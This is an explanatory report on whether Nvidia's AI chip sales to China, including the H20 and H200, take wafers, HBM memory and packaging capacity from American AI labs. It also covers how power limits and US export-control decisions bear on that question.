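# Do AI chip sales to China cost American labs computing power when electricity limits US growth?

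## What is the dispute, and what does it take to put an AI chip to work?

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of those sold on the open market, and since October 2022 the US government has limited which of them Nvidia may sell to China. The usual argument for those limits concerns what Chinese companies and the Chinese military would do with the computing power. A narrower dispute is over whether each chip sold to China means one fewer for American companies.

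Nvidia has said since 2025 that its sales to China take nothing from American customers. Critics answer that chips for both countries come from the same few factories, which cannot keep up with orders. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, states that each chip that goes to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. Electricity complicates both sides' arguments because chips need power to run. If American companies have no more places with enough power to run chips, losing some to China might reduce their computing power little or not at all.

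People in this dispute are often answering different questions. A chip in a warehouse has already used up its wafer and memory, so selling it can only hurt an American who wanted that chip, whereas making a new chip takes factory time that could have gone to something else. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, reaches a different conclusion for each case. It found only weak public evidence that selling existing stocks of the H200, an Nvidia chip from 2024, would take supply from American buyers, but strong evidence that making new ones would. The time frame also matters, since a sale that delays an American order this year could help pay for factories that make more chips three years from now. And even if American labs lost no chips, their lead could shrink because Chinese labs gained some.

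### From wafer to powered building

Nvidia owns no chip factories, or fabs. It orders the computing part of each chip from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS. TSMC spends months building circuits on a silicon disc, called a logic wafer, and then cuts the disc into computing dies. This work has to happen in a clean room because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Clean rooms are a large part of why fabs take so long to build. CNAS estimates that a new fab takes two to four years, sometimes longer.

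A computing die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the die busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. They stack memory dies on top of one another, and according to CNAS, HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers per gigabyte as the ordinary working memory in a laptop. New memory fabs also take years to build. SK Hynix and Micron have HBM plants under way, but IFP does not expect them to reach mass production before 2027.

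The memory makers have reasons to be cautious. Their industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated cycles of overbuilding and collapse bankrupted most of them. In 2023 and 2024 the survivors were losing money on memory and cut their investment in new fabs, just as demand for AI chips was taking off. TSMC also spent less in those years than in 2022. The supply of AI chips in 2026 therefore depends heavily on what a few cautious companies decided two or three years earlier.

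TSMC then joins the computing dies and HBM stacks into one package, using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Almost all the leading American AI chips go through this process, including Google's and Amazon's own designs. Packaging capacity seems quicker to add than fabs. CNAS identifies packaging as the bottleneck in AI chip production in 2023, and TSMC has greatly expanded its packaging capacity since then.

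The finished package goes into a server. Nvidia's DGX B200 server holds eight B200 chips, two Intel processors and the switches that carry data between the chips. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system fills a whole rack, with 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors. Taiwanese manufacturers assemble much of this equipment, and they can add an assembly line far faster than anyone can build a fab. But they still need general-purpose processors and ordinary memory, either of which can run short.

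The last requirement is a powered shell, a data-centre building with electricity and cooling connected, ready for chips. Cloud companies and specialist developers build them, and utilities supply the power unless the site generates its own. Construction takes roughly one to three years, and connecting to the grid can take longer than that where the grid has no spare capacity.

Running an AI chip takes more electricity than the chip's power rating suggests. Nvidia rates the B200 at up to 1,000 watts, but a complete DGX B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts for each of its eight chips, not counting the building's cooling. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia assumes 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

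A shortage at any point along this line holds up everything after it. IFP points out that spare wafers and memory yield no extra chips if TSMC has no capacity left to package them. Similarly, a finished chip can't be put to work without a powered shell to house it.

### Chip-bound, power-bound and displacement

A company is chip-bound when it has the power and buildings to run more chips than it can buy. It is power-bound when it has, or could buy, more chips than its powered data centres can run. If each chip needs p kilowatts, a company with N chips and P kilowatts of capacity can run N or P/p chips, whichever is smaller.

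Take a company with a 100-megawatt site for Rubin chips, which has room for 40,000 of them. Suppose it can get only 30,000. It is chip-bound, and if Nvidia then delivers 5,000 fewer, it runs 5,000 fewer. Now suppose instead that it has 50,000 on order. It is power-bound, and after losing 5,000 it still runs 40,000, exactly as before. (It might have wanted the extra chips for a site that opens next year, so the loss may only be late in showing up.)

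These labels fit a particular company at a particular time, but not the United States as a whole, because some firms can be short of chips while others are short of buildings to put them in. CNAS judges that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and that chips became the tighter limit in 2026.

Displacement means that an American buyer gets fewer chips, or gets them later, because chips went to China. IFP calls this "diversion", which is also the usual word for smuggling. In the example above, if the missing 5,000 chips went to China, the buyer suffers displacement in both cases but immediately loses working computing power only when it is chip-bound. People can agree that displacement happens and disagree about whether it does any harm.

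For chips already in stock, IFP asks whether even one American customer would have bought the chip at the price offered to the Chinese buyer. This test is easy to pass, and passing it shows that sales to China displaced some American purchases, but not how many.

IFP sets more conditions for new production: the Chinese and American orders need the same input, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone into chips for Americans. The last condition may not hold, because a wafer slot that Nvidia doesn't use for China might go to a smartphone company. Until recently, AI companies got more wafers largely by outbidding smartphone companies. American labs lose nothing if the Chinese order displaces phone chips, but they lose the whole slot if TSMC has already promised every slot and an American AI company is next in line.

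Supply elasticity is how much output rises when demand or price rises. If it is zero, every additional chip for one buyer comes from another. Fabs take years to build, so over a few months the elasticity for the scarcest parts is probably close to zero. Over five years it is certainly higher, and that alone may make the long-run answer differ from the short-run one.

### How a late chip reaches a lab

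The companies that train the leading American models get their computing power in different ways. Google, Meta and xAI own much of the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google also designs its own AI chips, with help from the American chip company Broadcom, and depends on TSMC to make them. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips too, so Nvidia's orders can take production capacity that Google could have used, even when Google never meant to buy those Nvidia chips.

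Displacement affects a lab that rents computing power through its cloud provider. If Nvidia ships chips late to a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler has less computing power to rent out, and the lab waits longer or pays more. IFP notes that hyperscalers already say a lack of computing power significantly limits their cloud business. According to CNAS, an AI company that runs short can tighten usage limits, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or serve a worse product. Anthropic, for example, has imposed stricter limits on use of its Claude models at peak hours.

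A lab that cannot rent enough chips sees a price or a waiting list, neither of which shows how much of the shortage is due to China. AI labs also don't bear the whole loss, because hyperscalers rent to banks, retailers and foreign companies too, and some of the missing chips would have gone to those customers. The number of chips displaced from American buyers is therefore an upper limit on what American labs lose directly, and is probably well above their actual loss.

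### The chips in question

Four Nvidia chips come up often in the dispute. The H20 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, the B200 to Blackwell, and Rubin to the generation of the same name. The table compares their speeds in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) using FP8, an 8-bit number format common in AI work. It gives "dense" speeds, which are half the "sparse" speeds that manufacturers often advertise. A chip can reach its sparse speed only when it can skip half of the numbers because they are zero.

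| Chip | Generation | Dense FP8 speed (petaflops) | Memory | Power draw of the chip alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 0.3 | 96 GB HBM3 | 400 W |
| H200 | Hopper | 2.0 | 141 GB HBM3e | up to 700 W |
| B200 | Blackwell | 4.5 | 180 GB HBM3e | up to 1,000 W |
| Rubin | Rubin | 17.5 | 288 GB HBM4 | about 1,800 W |

The H200 figures come from Nvidia's product page, with the sparse speed halved to get the dense speed. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) lists 36 dense petaflops for a server with eight B200s. Rubin's power draw is the least certain of the manufacturer's figures. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists no maximum for the chip, and the 1,800-watt figure is what the company assumed per chip when it compared one Rubin system with an older machine.

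The H20 row relies on a trade press article, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). TweakTown describes the H20 as a cut-down version of the H100, the original Hopper chip, and reports that the H100 is 6.68 times as fast. That ratio matches the two chips' dense FP8 speeds, so the figure is very likely comparable with the others.

By these numbers, an H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of an H20, and a Rubin chip has nearly nine times that of an H200. A total that mixes different kinds of chips is therefore close to meaningless, and a headline about "a million chips for China" isn't very informative unless it names the model. Memory rises far more slowly than speed. The B200 does about fifteen times the arithmetic of the H20 with less than twice the memory, so the H20 uses much more HBM per unit of computing. The H20 is also better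 at running finished models than its FP8 speed suggests, because that work often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on arithmetic. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, against the H200's 4.8.

Newer chips also do more computation per watt. In the table, Rubin does between three and four times as much FP8 arithmetic per watt as the H200. An American company limited by power therefore has a clear reason to skip the H200 and wait for a newer chip.

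### The export decisions so far

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the Biden administration's export limits. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of the chips to China in 2024 (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). American policy has since changed direction several times. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of licensing exports.

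- April 2025: The government began to require a licence for H20 exports to China, which halted sales, and Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge.
- July 2025: The government reversed course, and Nvidia said that it would resume H20 sales.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.
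- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect, opening H200 exports to case-by-case review if the exporter certifies, among other things, that American orders will not suffer.
- 19 November 2026: An interim BIS rule came into force that, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

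## What did Nvidia claim in 2025, and was it true of the H20?

On 27 August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that people in the industry were saying everything had sold out, including the H100 and H200. In the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he adds that large cloud companies were renting capacity from one another and that AI start-ups were scrambling to find any. Media reports of a shortage followed, along with a rumour that the H20 had reduced the supply of Nvidia's other chips.

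Nvidia responded on the social network X on 2 September. It said that it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay, and that selling the H20 had "no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products", as quoted by TipRanks, a financial news site. Soon afterwards, a spokesperson objected to the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, by saying, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world" (Gizmodo, *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*). This second claim is much harder to defend because it covers every chip that Nvidia has sold abroad, whereas the statement on X was only about the effect of selling the H20 at that time.

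### Sold out in the cloud, in stock at Nvidia

Huang and the company were probably talking about different markets, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) finds their two messages incompatible, on the grounds that a product cannot be both scarce and plentiful. A cloud company buys a chip once and then rents it out by the hour for years. Nvidia meant that its cloud partners could rent out every Hopper chip they had running, while Nvidia itself still had new ones to sell.

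New Hopper chips can sell slowly even while old ones rent well. A start-up that needs computing power this week can't use a chip in Nvidia's warehouse until a cloud company buys and installs it, and the cloud company would usually rather buy a Blackwell. Huang said on the August call that Blackwell would do about ten times as much per watt as Hopper on reasoning models.

Sales and rents followed this pattern. IFP reports that combined sales of the H100 and H200 peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 127,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and 23,000 in the fourth. Over 2025, the typical rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to about $4.00. Nvidia's claim that it had spare Hoppers is therefore quite believable.

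The company made no such claim about Blackwell, saying only that the H20 had not reduced Blackwell supply. That supply matters most to American labs because they were waiting for Blackwells. IFP cites a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025.

### The argument in Washington

Nvidia had support from the White House. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Trade lawyer Thomas Howell quotes him in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a post for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and concludes that the bill addresses a shortage that does not exist. His only evidence is Kratsios's remark and Nvidia's own "never deprive" statement. Kratsios's forecast was also wrong if CNAS is right that chips became the tighter limit in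 2026.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, replied to Nvidia in a letter to Senate leaders on 9 September. Its president, Brad Carson, and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass wrote that chips for China use the same memory, substrates and packaging lines as chips for Americans. They also quoted Huang as saying that everything had sold out, but left out the words "the buzz is". The omission made his report of industry talk look like an admission about Nvidia's own inventory.

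Carson and Cass argued more convincingly that if chips really are plentiful, a rule that serves Americans first should cost Nvidia nothing, since it could fill the American orders and then sell to China. Howell answers that the licensing paperwork would slow deliveries to everyone. That is a fair objection to the bill, but it's irrelevant to whether the H20 took anything from Americans.

Nvidia did not explain why there would be no impact. It may have meant that the H20s already existed, so selling them used no factory capacity, that their parts were no use for better chips, or that its suppliers could make enough for everybody.

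### Were the chips already built?

Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s in late July 2025, according to the unnamed sources in Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025), a Reuters story. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia sold about a million in 2024. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won’t Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report* relays that some of the unsold chips were unfinished and still needed packaging.

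Nvidia's accounts are at least compatible with the reported stock of 650,000 H20 chips. When the April restriction stopped sales, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and for purchases it had already committed to. Spread over 650,000 chips, that is about $7,000 each. Brookings puts H20 revenue in 2024 at $12 billion to $15 billion, which implies a selling price of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip. A cost of around half that price is plausible.

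On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in May 2025, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that the H20 had no market outside China, and Huang said the stock "cannot be sold or repurposed". Outside analysts mostly agreed. Matthew Bryson of the investment firm Wedbush told Sternlicht (2025), in *Nvidia’s chips are among the world’s hottest commodities*, that the chips were going to China because anyone with a choice would pick something better.

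Yet three months later Kress reported selling about $650 million of H20s to an unrestricted customer outside China, which is between 43,000 and 54,000 chips at the prices above. The sale shows that Kress had been wrong about the market in May, but it isn't evidence of American demand, because Nvidia did not name the buyer or its country.

The H20 was also a better buy than its reputation suggests, at least for some work. At IFP's H200 prices of $27,000 to $34,000, an H20 at the Chinese price cost about three times as much as an H200 per unit of FP8 arithmetic, but only about half as much per unit of memory speed. An American company that mainly runs finished models might have wanted H20s. But Bryson and another of Sternlicht's interviewees pointed out that cheap H20s could have taken sales from Blackwell, which gave Nvidia a reason not to offer them to such a company. The write-down is therefore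 good evidence that Nvidia saw no attractive American market, but weaker evidence that no American buyer existed.

The computing power involved was small in any case. The 650,000 H20s could do about as much FP8 arithmetic as 43,000 B200s. Nvidia said in August that it was producing about 1,000 Blackwell racks a week, with 72 chips in each, so the entire H20 stock equaled about four days of that output in FP8 arithmetic, or about three weeks in memory.

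For chips in stock, then, "no impact" was close to true, but the claim had barely been tested. By 27 August, Nvidia had not shipped any H20s to China under the new licences. Kress said Nvidia had enough ready to ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth that quarter if politics allowed.

### Could the parts have gone into better chips?

The strongest support for this reading comes from the H20's memory. In July 2024 Nvidia approved Samsung's HBM3 for use in its processors for the first time, but only in the H20 for the time being, three people told Reuters (The Japan Times, 2024). The Korea Times (2024) reported that Samsung's newer HBM3E had still not met Nvidia's standards. The H200 and B200 use HBM3E, so the Samsung HBM3 in an H20 was not taken from a Blackwell.

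Samsung seems to have had trouble finding Western customers in general. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Samsung failed to break into the supply chain for Western AI chips and sold 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly to China. Samsung might instead have used the same factory space to make other memory that Americans wanted, but that is a looser connection than the one Carson and Cass drew when they wrote of the same scarce memory stacks.

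Packaging also looks fairly separate by 2025. Reuters, citing the tech publication The Information, reported that Amkor Technology, an Arizona company, handled the H20's advanced packaging. Each H20 that went to Amkor left more room on TSMC's own lines. The amount depends on how many of the packaging steps Amkor did and whether it could have packaged Blackwells instead, and neither is public.

The H20's computing die, however, is the GH100, the same die used in the H100, Wccftech (2023) reported. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* explains that TSMC makes it on its 4N process, in the same Tainan building as its other chips of that generation. Before packaging, an H20 die could have gone into a far faster chip, and the wafer capacity used for H20s could have gone to other chips altogether.

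After the April 2025 restriction, Nvidia cancelled the capacity it had booked at TSMC for the H20, and TSMC used the production lines to make other chips for other customers, according to The Information's sources, as cited in The Standard's *Nvidia’s China restart faces production obstacles, The Information reports*. So the wafer slots did have other uses. But if Nvidia had been short of wafers for Blackwell, it would presumably have tried to convert the slots instead of giving them up, which suggests that something else was limiting Blackwell that spring. It is not public whether the other customers were American AI companies or, say, phone makers.

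Nvidia's accounts also show that some of the H20's parts had another use. The company had expected a charge of $5.5 billion, but the final figure was about $1 billion lower because it could reuse what Kress called "certain materials". Kress did not say which, but they may have been unpackaged dies, substrates or server parts. Nvidia therefore avoided roughly a fifth of the expected loss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the H20 used an entirely separate supply of parts.

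### Could suppliers make enough for everyone?

If Nvidia had only been clearing old stock, the question of factory capacity would hardly arise. But in July 2025 it very probably ordered more. The sequence is a little confusing because the reports changed within two weeks:

- Mid-July: Nvidia told Chinese customers that H20 supplies were limited, and The Information reported that it had no plans to restart production. Huang said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months.
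- 21 July: TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported no sign of new orders to Nvidia's suppliers.
- 29 July: Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC the week before. One of its two sources said that strong Chinese demand had changed the company's mind about relying on stock.
- Around 21 August: Nvidia told Amkor and Samsung to stop work on the H20. Beijing had been urging Chinese companies to avoid the chip, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Asks Suppliers to Halt H20 Work, Information Says* (2025).

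The report of the July order relies on two anonymous sources, and neither Nvidia nor TSMC confirmed it. The sources gave a specific number, though. On 27 August, after the reported halt and six days before the "no impact" statement, Kress also said that Nvidia could still build more H20s if it received more licences and orders. Asked about the halt, Nvidia said only that it constantly manages its supply chain to suit market conditions.

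The new order had probably produced few finished chips by then. A wafer on this family of processes takes about three months to make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 AI GPU inventory is limited*. Wafers started in late July would have come out in late October, two months after Amkor had stopped. Any chips Amkor packaged in August most likely came from the older, half-finished stock. Whether TSMC ever finished the new wafers is unknown.

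Making 300,000 H20s would have taken around 5,000 wafers, since the chip's GH100 die measures 814 square millimetres, according to SemiAnalysis, and a wafer has room for about 60 of them. TSMC had no spare capacity for these wafers, so another customer would have had to wait. Tom's Hardware cites two people who said that TSMC's fabs were running at full utilisation, and TrendForce warned in July that the lack of spare capacity could hold back further H20 production.

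Huang's nine-month figure is also evidence against the idea that supply expands to meet Chinese demand. A supply chain with spare capacity could have restarted in about three months, the time the wafers take. The rest of the delay presumably came from having to win back factory slots and line up memory and packaging. Nvidia has argued that foreign sales expand the market for American businesses. That may be true over several years, as factories catch up with demand, but it could not have been true of H20s ordered in July 2025 for delivery the following spring.

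### The H20s of 2024

Nvidia's claim that it never deprives American customers is hardest to defend for the roughly one million H20s it sold in 2024. Wafers were easy to get in 2023. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its 5-nanometre capacity, because phone and PC makers were buying less, and reported that Nvidia had no trouble securing more wafers. Shortages of CoWoS packaging and HBM kept the H100 sold out into early 2024.

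Nvidia then added the H20, a chip for China that needed both. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) said they had expected packaging capacity to catch up with demand around the middle of 2024, but dropped that forecast when they learned of the H20, which also uses CoWoS packaging. They were forecasting, not measuring, but they wrote before anyone was arguing about whether H20 sales hurt Americans.

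The H20 and H100 use the same die and packaging process, and the H20 has more memory, so in principle the parts for one H20 would have made at least one H100, which would have been 6.7 times as fast. Some H20s may have used dies too flawed for an H100, since a cut-down chip can run with part of its die switched off. But Nvidia wasn't short of dies, and a flawed die takes up as much packaging capacity as a perfect one.

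A million H20s is more than the 791,000 H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in its best quarter. But Americans surely missed out on fewer than a million H100s, because demand for Hopper chips faded after the autumn of 2024 and some of the extra chips would have gone to buyers in other countries. The H20 also competed less with the H100 for memory once Samsung became a supplier. Nvidia approved Samsung's HBM only in July 2024, so H20s built before then must have used memory from its other suppliers, which the H100 also needed. Later H20s could use Samsung stacks that Nvidia wasn't putting in any other chip.

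The price difference is the best argument on Nvidia's side. The H20 sells for $12,000 to $15,000, around half the price of a full-speed Hopper, so a company with scarce packaging slots would seem to have little reason to use them on it. Nvidia may have been willing to give up some profit to keep Chinese developers on its software and away from Huawei's chips, a motive it has more or less acknowledged. That explanation seems more likely for the first half of 2024, when packaging was tightest. For the end of the year, it seems more likely that the slots were less scarce than they appeared.

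Even a large number of missing H100s might have reduced American labs' computing power only slightly at first, if CNAS is right that electricity was the usual limit in 2024.

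## Do chips for China use the same scarce factories, memory and packaging as chips for Americans?

By 2025 Nvidia could build the H20 partly from memory that its better chips did not use. It has much less room to do that with the H200, a full-speed chip with newer memory. Almost everything in the H200 has some connection to chips that Americans are waiting for, but some of these connections are much stronger than others. The case that sales to China displace chips for Americans depends on which connections matter.

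According to IFP, making new chips for China displaces chips for Americans if both need the same input, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise go into a comparable or better chip for Americans. One such input is enough, because TSMC can't finish a chip without both memory and packaging capacity. IFP judges it highly likely that H200 production in 2026 meets all three conditions.

IFP distinguishes two ways that chips can compete for an input. In unit rivalry, both chips need the identical part. The H200 and B200 use the same eight-layer stack of HBM3e memory, so each stack that Nvidia puts in an H200 is unavailable for a B200. In capacity rivalry, the chips need different parts made on largely the same equipment. Rubin needs HBM4 and cannot use an H200's stacks, but SK Hynix makes the memory dies for both on the same process, so making dies for the H200 leaves less capacity to make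 them for Rubin. IFP sets the threshold for capacity rivalry at about 70 percent shared equipment and acknowledges that this cutoff is not sharp.

The table, based on IFP's descriptions, compares the H200 with three chips that American labs use or are waiting for. The TPU v7 is a tensor processing unit, Google's own type of AI chip.

| Chip | TSMC process | Memory | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 4N (5nm family) | HBM3e, 8 layers | CoWoS-S |
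| B200 | 4NP (5nm family) | HBM3e, 8 layers | CoWoS-L |
| Rubin | 3nm | HBM4 | CoWoS-L |
| TPU v7 | 3nm | HBM3e, 8 layers | CoWoS-S |

The TPU v7 uses the same memory and packaging as the H200. The B200 exactly matches only the memory, and Rubin exactly matches neither. This overlap is a poor guide to who loses supply first, because Nvidia decides what goes into its own chips but not into Google's.

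### Wafers

The nanometre labels are names for generations of TSMC's manufacturing process, not measurements. The H200's 4N and the B200's 4NP are both versions of the 4nm process that TSMC customised for Nvidia, and TSMC counts 4nm as part of its 5nm family. According to IFP, the versions within that family use the same main machines with different settings, such as the temperature and pressure at each step. TSMC can therefore switch a production line from the H200's Hopper dies to the B200's Blackwell dies without re-equipping it. IFP classes this competition between different wafers as capacity rivalry, but it is very close to unit rivalry.

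Rubin and the TPU v7 use the newer 3nm process. TSMC says that its 5nm and 3nm processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and it has been using that overlap to convert older lines to newer processes. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) on 16 July, chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was still converting 5nm tools in Taiwan to 3nm and shifting capacity among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm processes.

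Converting 5nm lines to 3nm matters more than usual now because the new 3nm factories are not ready. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) lists one due in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and two more, in Japan and Tainan, in 2028. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, Wei told investors in October that TSMC doesn't normally add capacity for a process once it has reached its planned size. TSMC is making an exception for 3nm, but until the first of those fabs opens, additional 3nm wafers have to come from converted lines or from running existing ones harder. An H200 order that keeps a 5nm line busy could therefore delay Rubins and TPUs, even though neither could use the H200's wafers.

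It is harder to say how much making H200s would delay the conversion of 5nm lines to 3nm. A 3nm line needs some machines that a 5nm line doesn't have, and TSMC said in October that equipment was in short supply. If TSMC is waiting for those machines, clearing H200s off a 5nm line would not speed up its conversion. IFP seems to recognise this uncertainty, since it suggests that BIS ask TSMC whether orders for Hopper chips affect the conversion schedule and by how much.

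The number of wafers is also modest. The H200 uses the same large die as the H20, and about 60 fit on a wafer, so a million H200s would take around 17,000 wafers before allowing for defects. IFP cites forecasts that TSMC's 3nm lines will start 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is about 17,000 wafers every three days. If TSMC spread a loss of that size evenly, most of its customers would hardly notice. Nvidia would lose a much larger share of its wafers if the whole loss came out of its allotment.

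### Memory

Memory is where chips for China and chips for Americans compete most directly. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e and a B200 uses eight. IFP says in one place that the B200's stacks have twelve layers, which would make the competition less direct, but it treats them as eight-layer stacks in the rest of its study. The chips' memory sizes support eight layers. The H200 has 141 gigabytes, or 23.5 per stack, and the B200 has 180 gigabytes, or 22.5 per stack. A twelve-layer stack of the same dies would hold about 50% more.

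Nvidia buys the memory stacks for both the B200 and the H200, so it can move stacks from B200s to H200s without any change by SK Hynix or Micron. IFP expects Chinese orders to affect the B200 and the TPU v7 first. That seems right for the B200. But Chinese orders would affect the TPU v7 only if a memory maker sold Nvidia stacks that were going to Google, which would be hard once it had promised them to Google.

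IFP also sorts memory stacks by type, not by manufacturer. Nvidia avoided the shortage with the H20 by using Samsung memory that it was not putting in its better chips, and in principle it could do the same with the H200. The H200 and Blackwell would then use the same type of stack without competing for the same supply. But Nvidia would have to accept a supplier's HBM3e for the H200 while refusing it for Blackwell, and IFP gives no sign that Nvidia has done so.

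The H200 uses HBM3e memory and Rubin uses HBM4, but the two can compete for memory dies. SK Hynix and Micron each use one process to make dies for both kinds of memory, while Samsung makes its HBM4 dies on a newer process than its HBM3e dies. IFP puts SK Hynix and Micron's combined share of the HBM market at almost 80 percent, but that figure is based on sales in the second quarter of 2025 and may be badly out of date. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Korean report on SK Hynix's earnings call, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). If Bernstein is right, much more of the world's HBM4 now comes from Samsung, whose HBM3e and HBM4 dies do not compete directly, and the H200 affects Rubin less than IFP's market shares imply.

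Some competition remains even at Samsung, because making HBM involves more than making the dies. To turn ordinary memory into HBM, a manufacturer etches narrow vertical channels through each die, fills them with copper to carry signals and power, and bonds the dies into a stack. HBM3e and HBM4 use the same core machines for the channels, though with different settings. Bonding can also limit output. SK Hynix gets nearly all of its bonding machines from one company, Hanmi, and IFP thinks these machines constrain SK Hynix's output at least as much as wafer supply does. So making an H200 might reduce the memory available for Rubin at one supplier but not at another, depending on which step is slowest there.

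These looser links will probably matter more from now on. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects to ship more HBM4 than HBM3e in the last quarter of 2026. As American orders move from Blackwell to Rubin, fewer of them will need the same memory stacks as an H200.

The memory shortage might also leave American labs with less memory in each chip, even if they receive every chip they order. On its October call, SK Hynix said that some customers were moving from twelve layers of memory to eight to spread a limited supply across more chips (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Nvidia is rumoured to be one of them. SK Hynix said that denser dies in the next version of HBM4 would make up much of the difference.

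### Packaging

CoWoS comes in several versions. The H200 uses CoWoS-S, in which the computing die and the memory sit side by side on a single slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Blackwell and Rubin use CoWoS-L, which replaces the slab with small silicon bridges set in a cheaper organic layer. Both versions use the same machines to cut and attach the dies, but not all the same machines to make the layer underneath.

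TSMC can shift at least some packaging capacity between CoWoS-S, which the H200 uses, and CoWoS-L. In early 2025 Huang announced that Nvidia was moving from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L for Blackwell, and analysts predicted that CoWoS-L would rise from 35 percent of all CoWoS capacity in the first quarter to 45 percent in the second. Steady H200 orders would give TSMC a reason to keep more CoWoS-S capacity running. Google's TPU v7 is more directly exposed than Blackwell because it also needs CoWoS-S. Google was already short of packaging in late 2025, when IFP reports that TSMC could not provide all the capacity Google had requested through Broadcom. CNAS says that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million as a result.

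TSMC apparently does little of the packaging for China. Otherwise, packaging would be the best argument for a loss to Google. IFP's industry sources say that Amkor, which also packaged the H20, handles most of this work for the H200, under an agreement to use TSMC's technology. An H200 packaged by Amkor doesn't take a slot at TSMC. It might still take one from an American chip at Amkor, but Amkor's capacity is not public. On the available evidence, packaging is the weakest of the three links between H200s for China and chips for Americans, although it looks like one of the strongest in the table.

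### From a packaging shortage to a wafer and memory shortage

The scarcest input has changed since the AI boom began. In 2023, packaging limited production while TSMC had advanced wafers to spare. TSMC then built more packaging lines, and the total computing power of new AI chips more than tripled each year until fab capacity began to limit production. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3nm lines were running at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. By the end of that year, they were running at or above 100 percent, partly because TSMC put off maintenance.

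In November 2025 Wei said that demand was about three times what TSMC could produce. The figure has become standard evidence in the dispute, but according to IFP, Wei was talking about 3nm, which the H200 does not use. There is less evidence about the H200's own process, but it also points to tight supply. Industry sources said that 5nm lines were fully booked through at least the first half of 2026, and TSMC's later results are consistent with that. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that the 5nm family's share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 28 percent in the third. But the company's total revenue grew by 16 percent, so 5nm sales were roughly flat, which suggests that the lines were still in use.

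The other qualification is that "three times" measures what customers asked for, and customers who expect rationing ask for more than they need. After the pandemic, chip buyers placed double orders to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers built factories for demand that didn't exist. Wei told investors in July that he believed every one of his customers, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC marks the total down.

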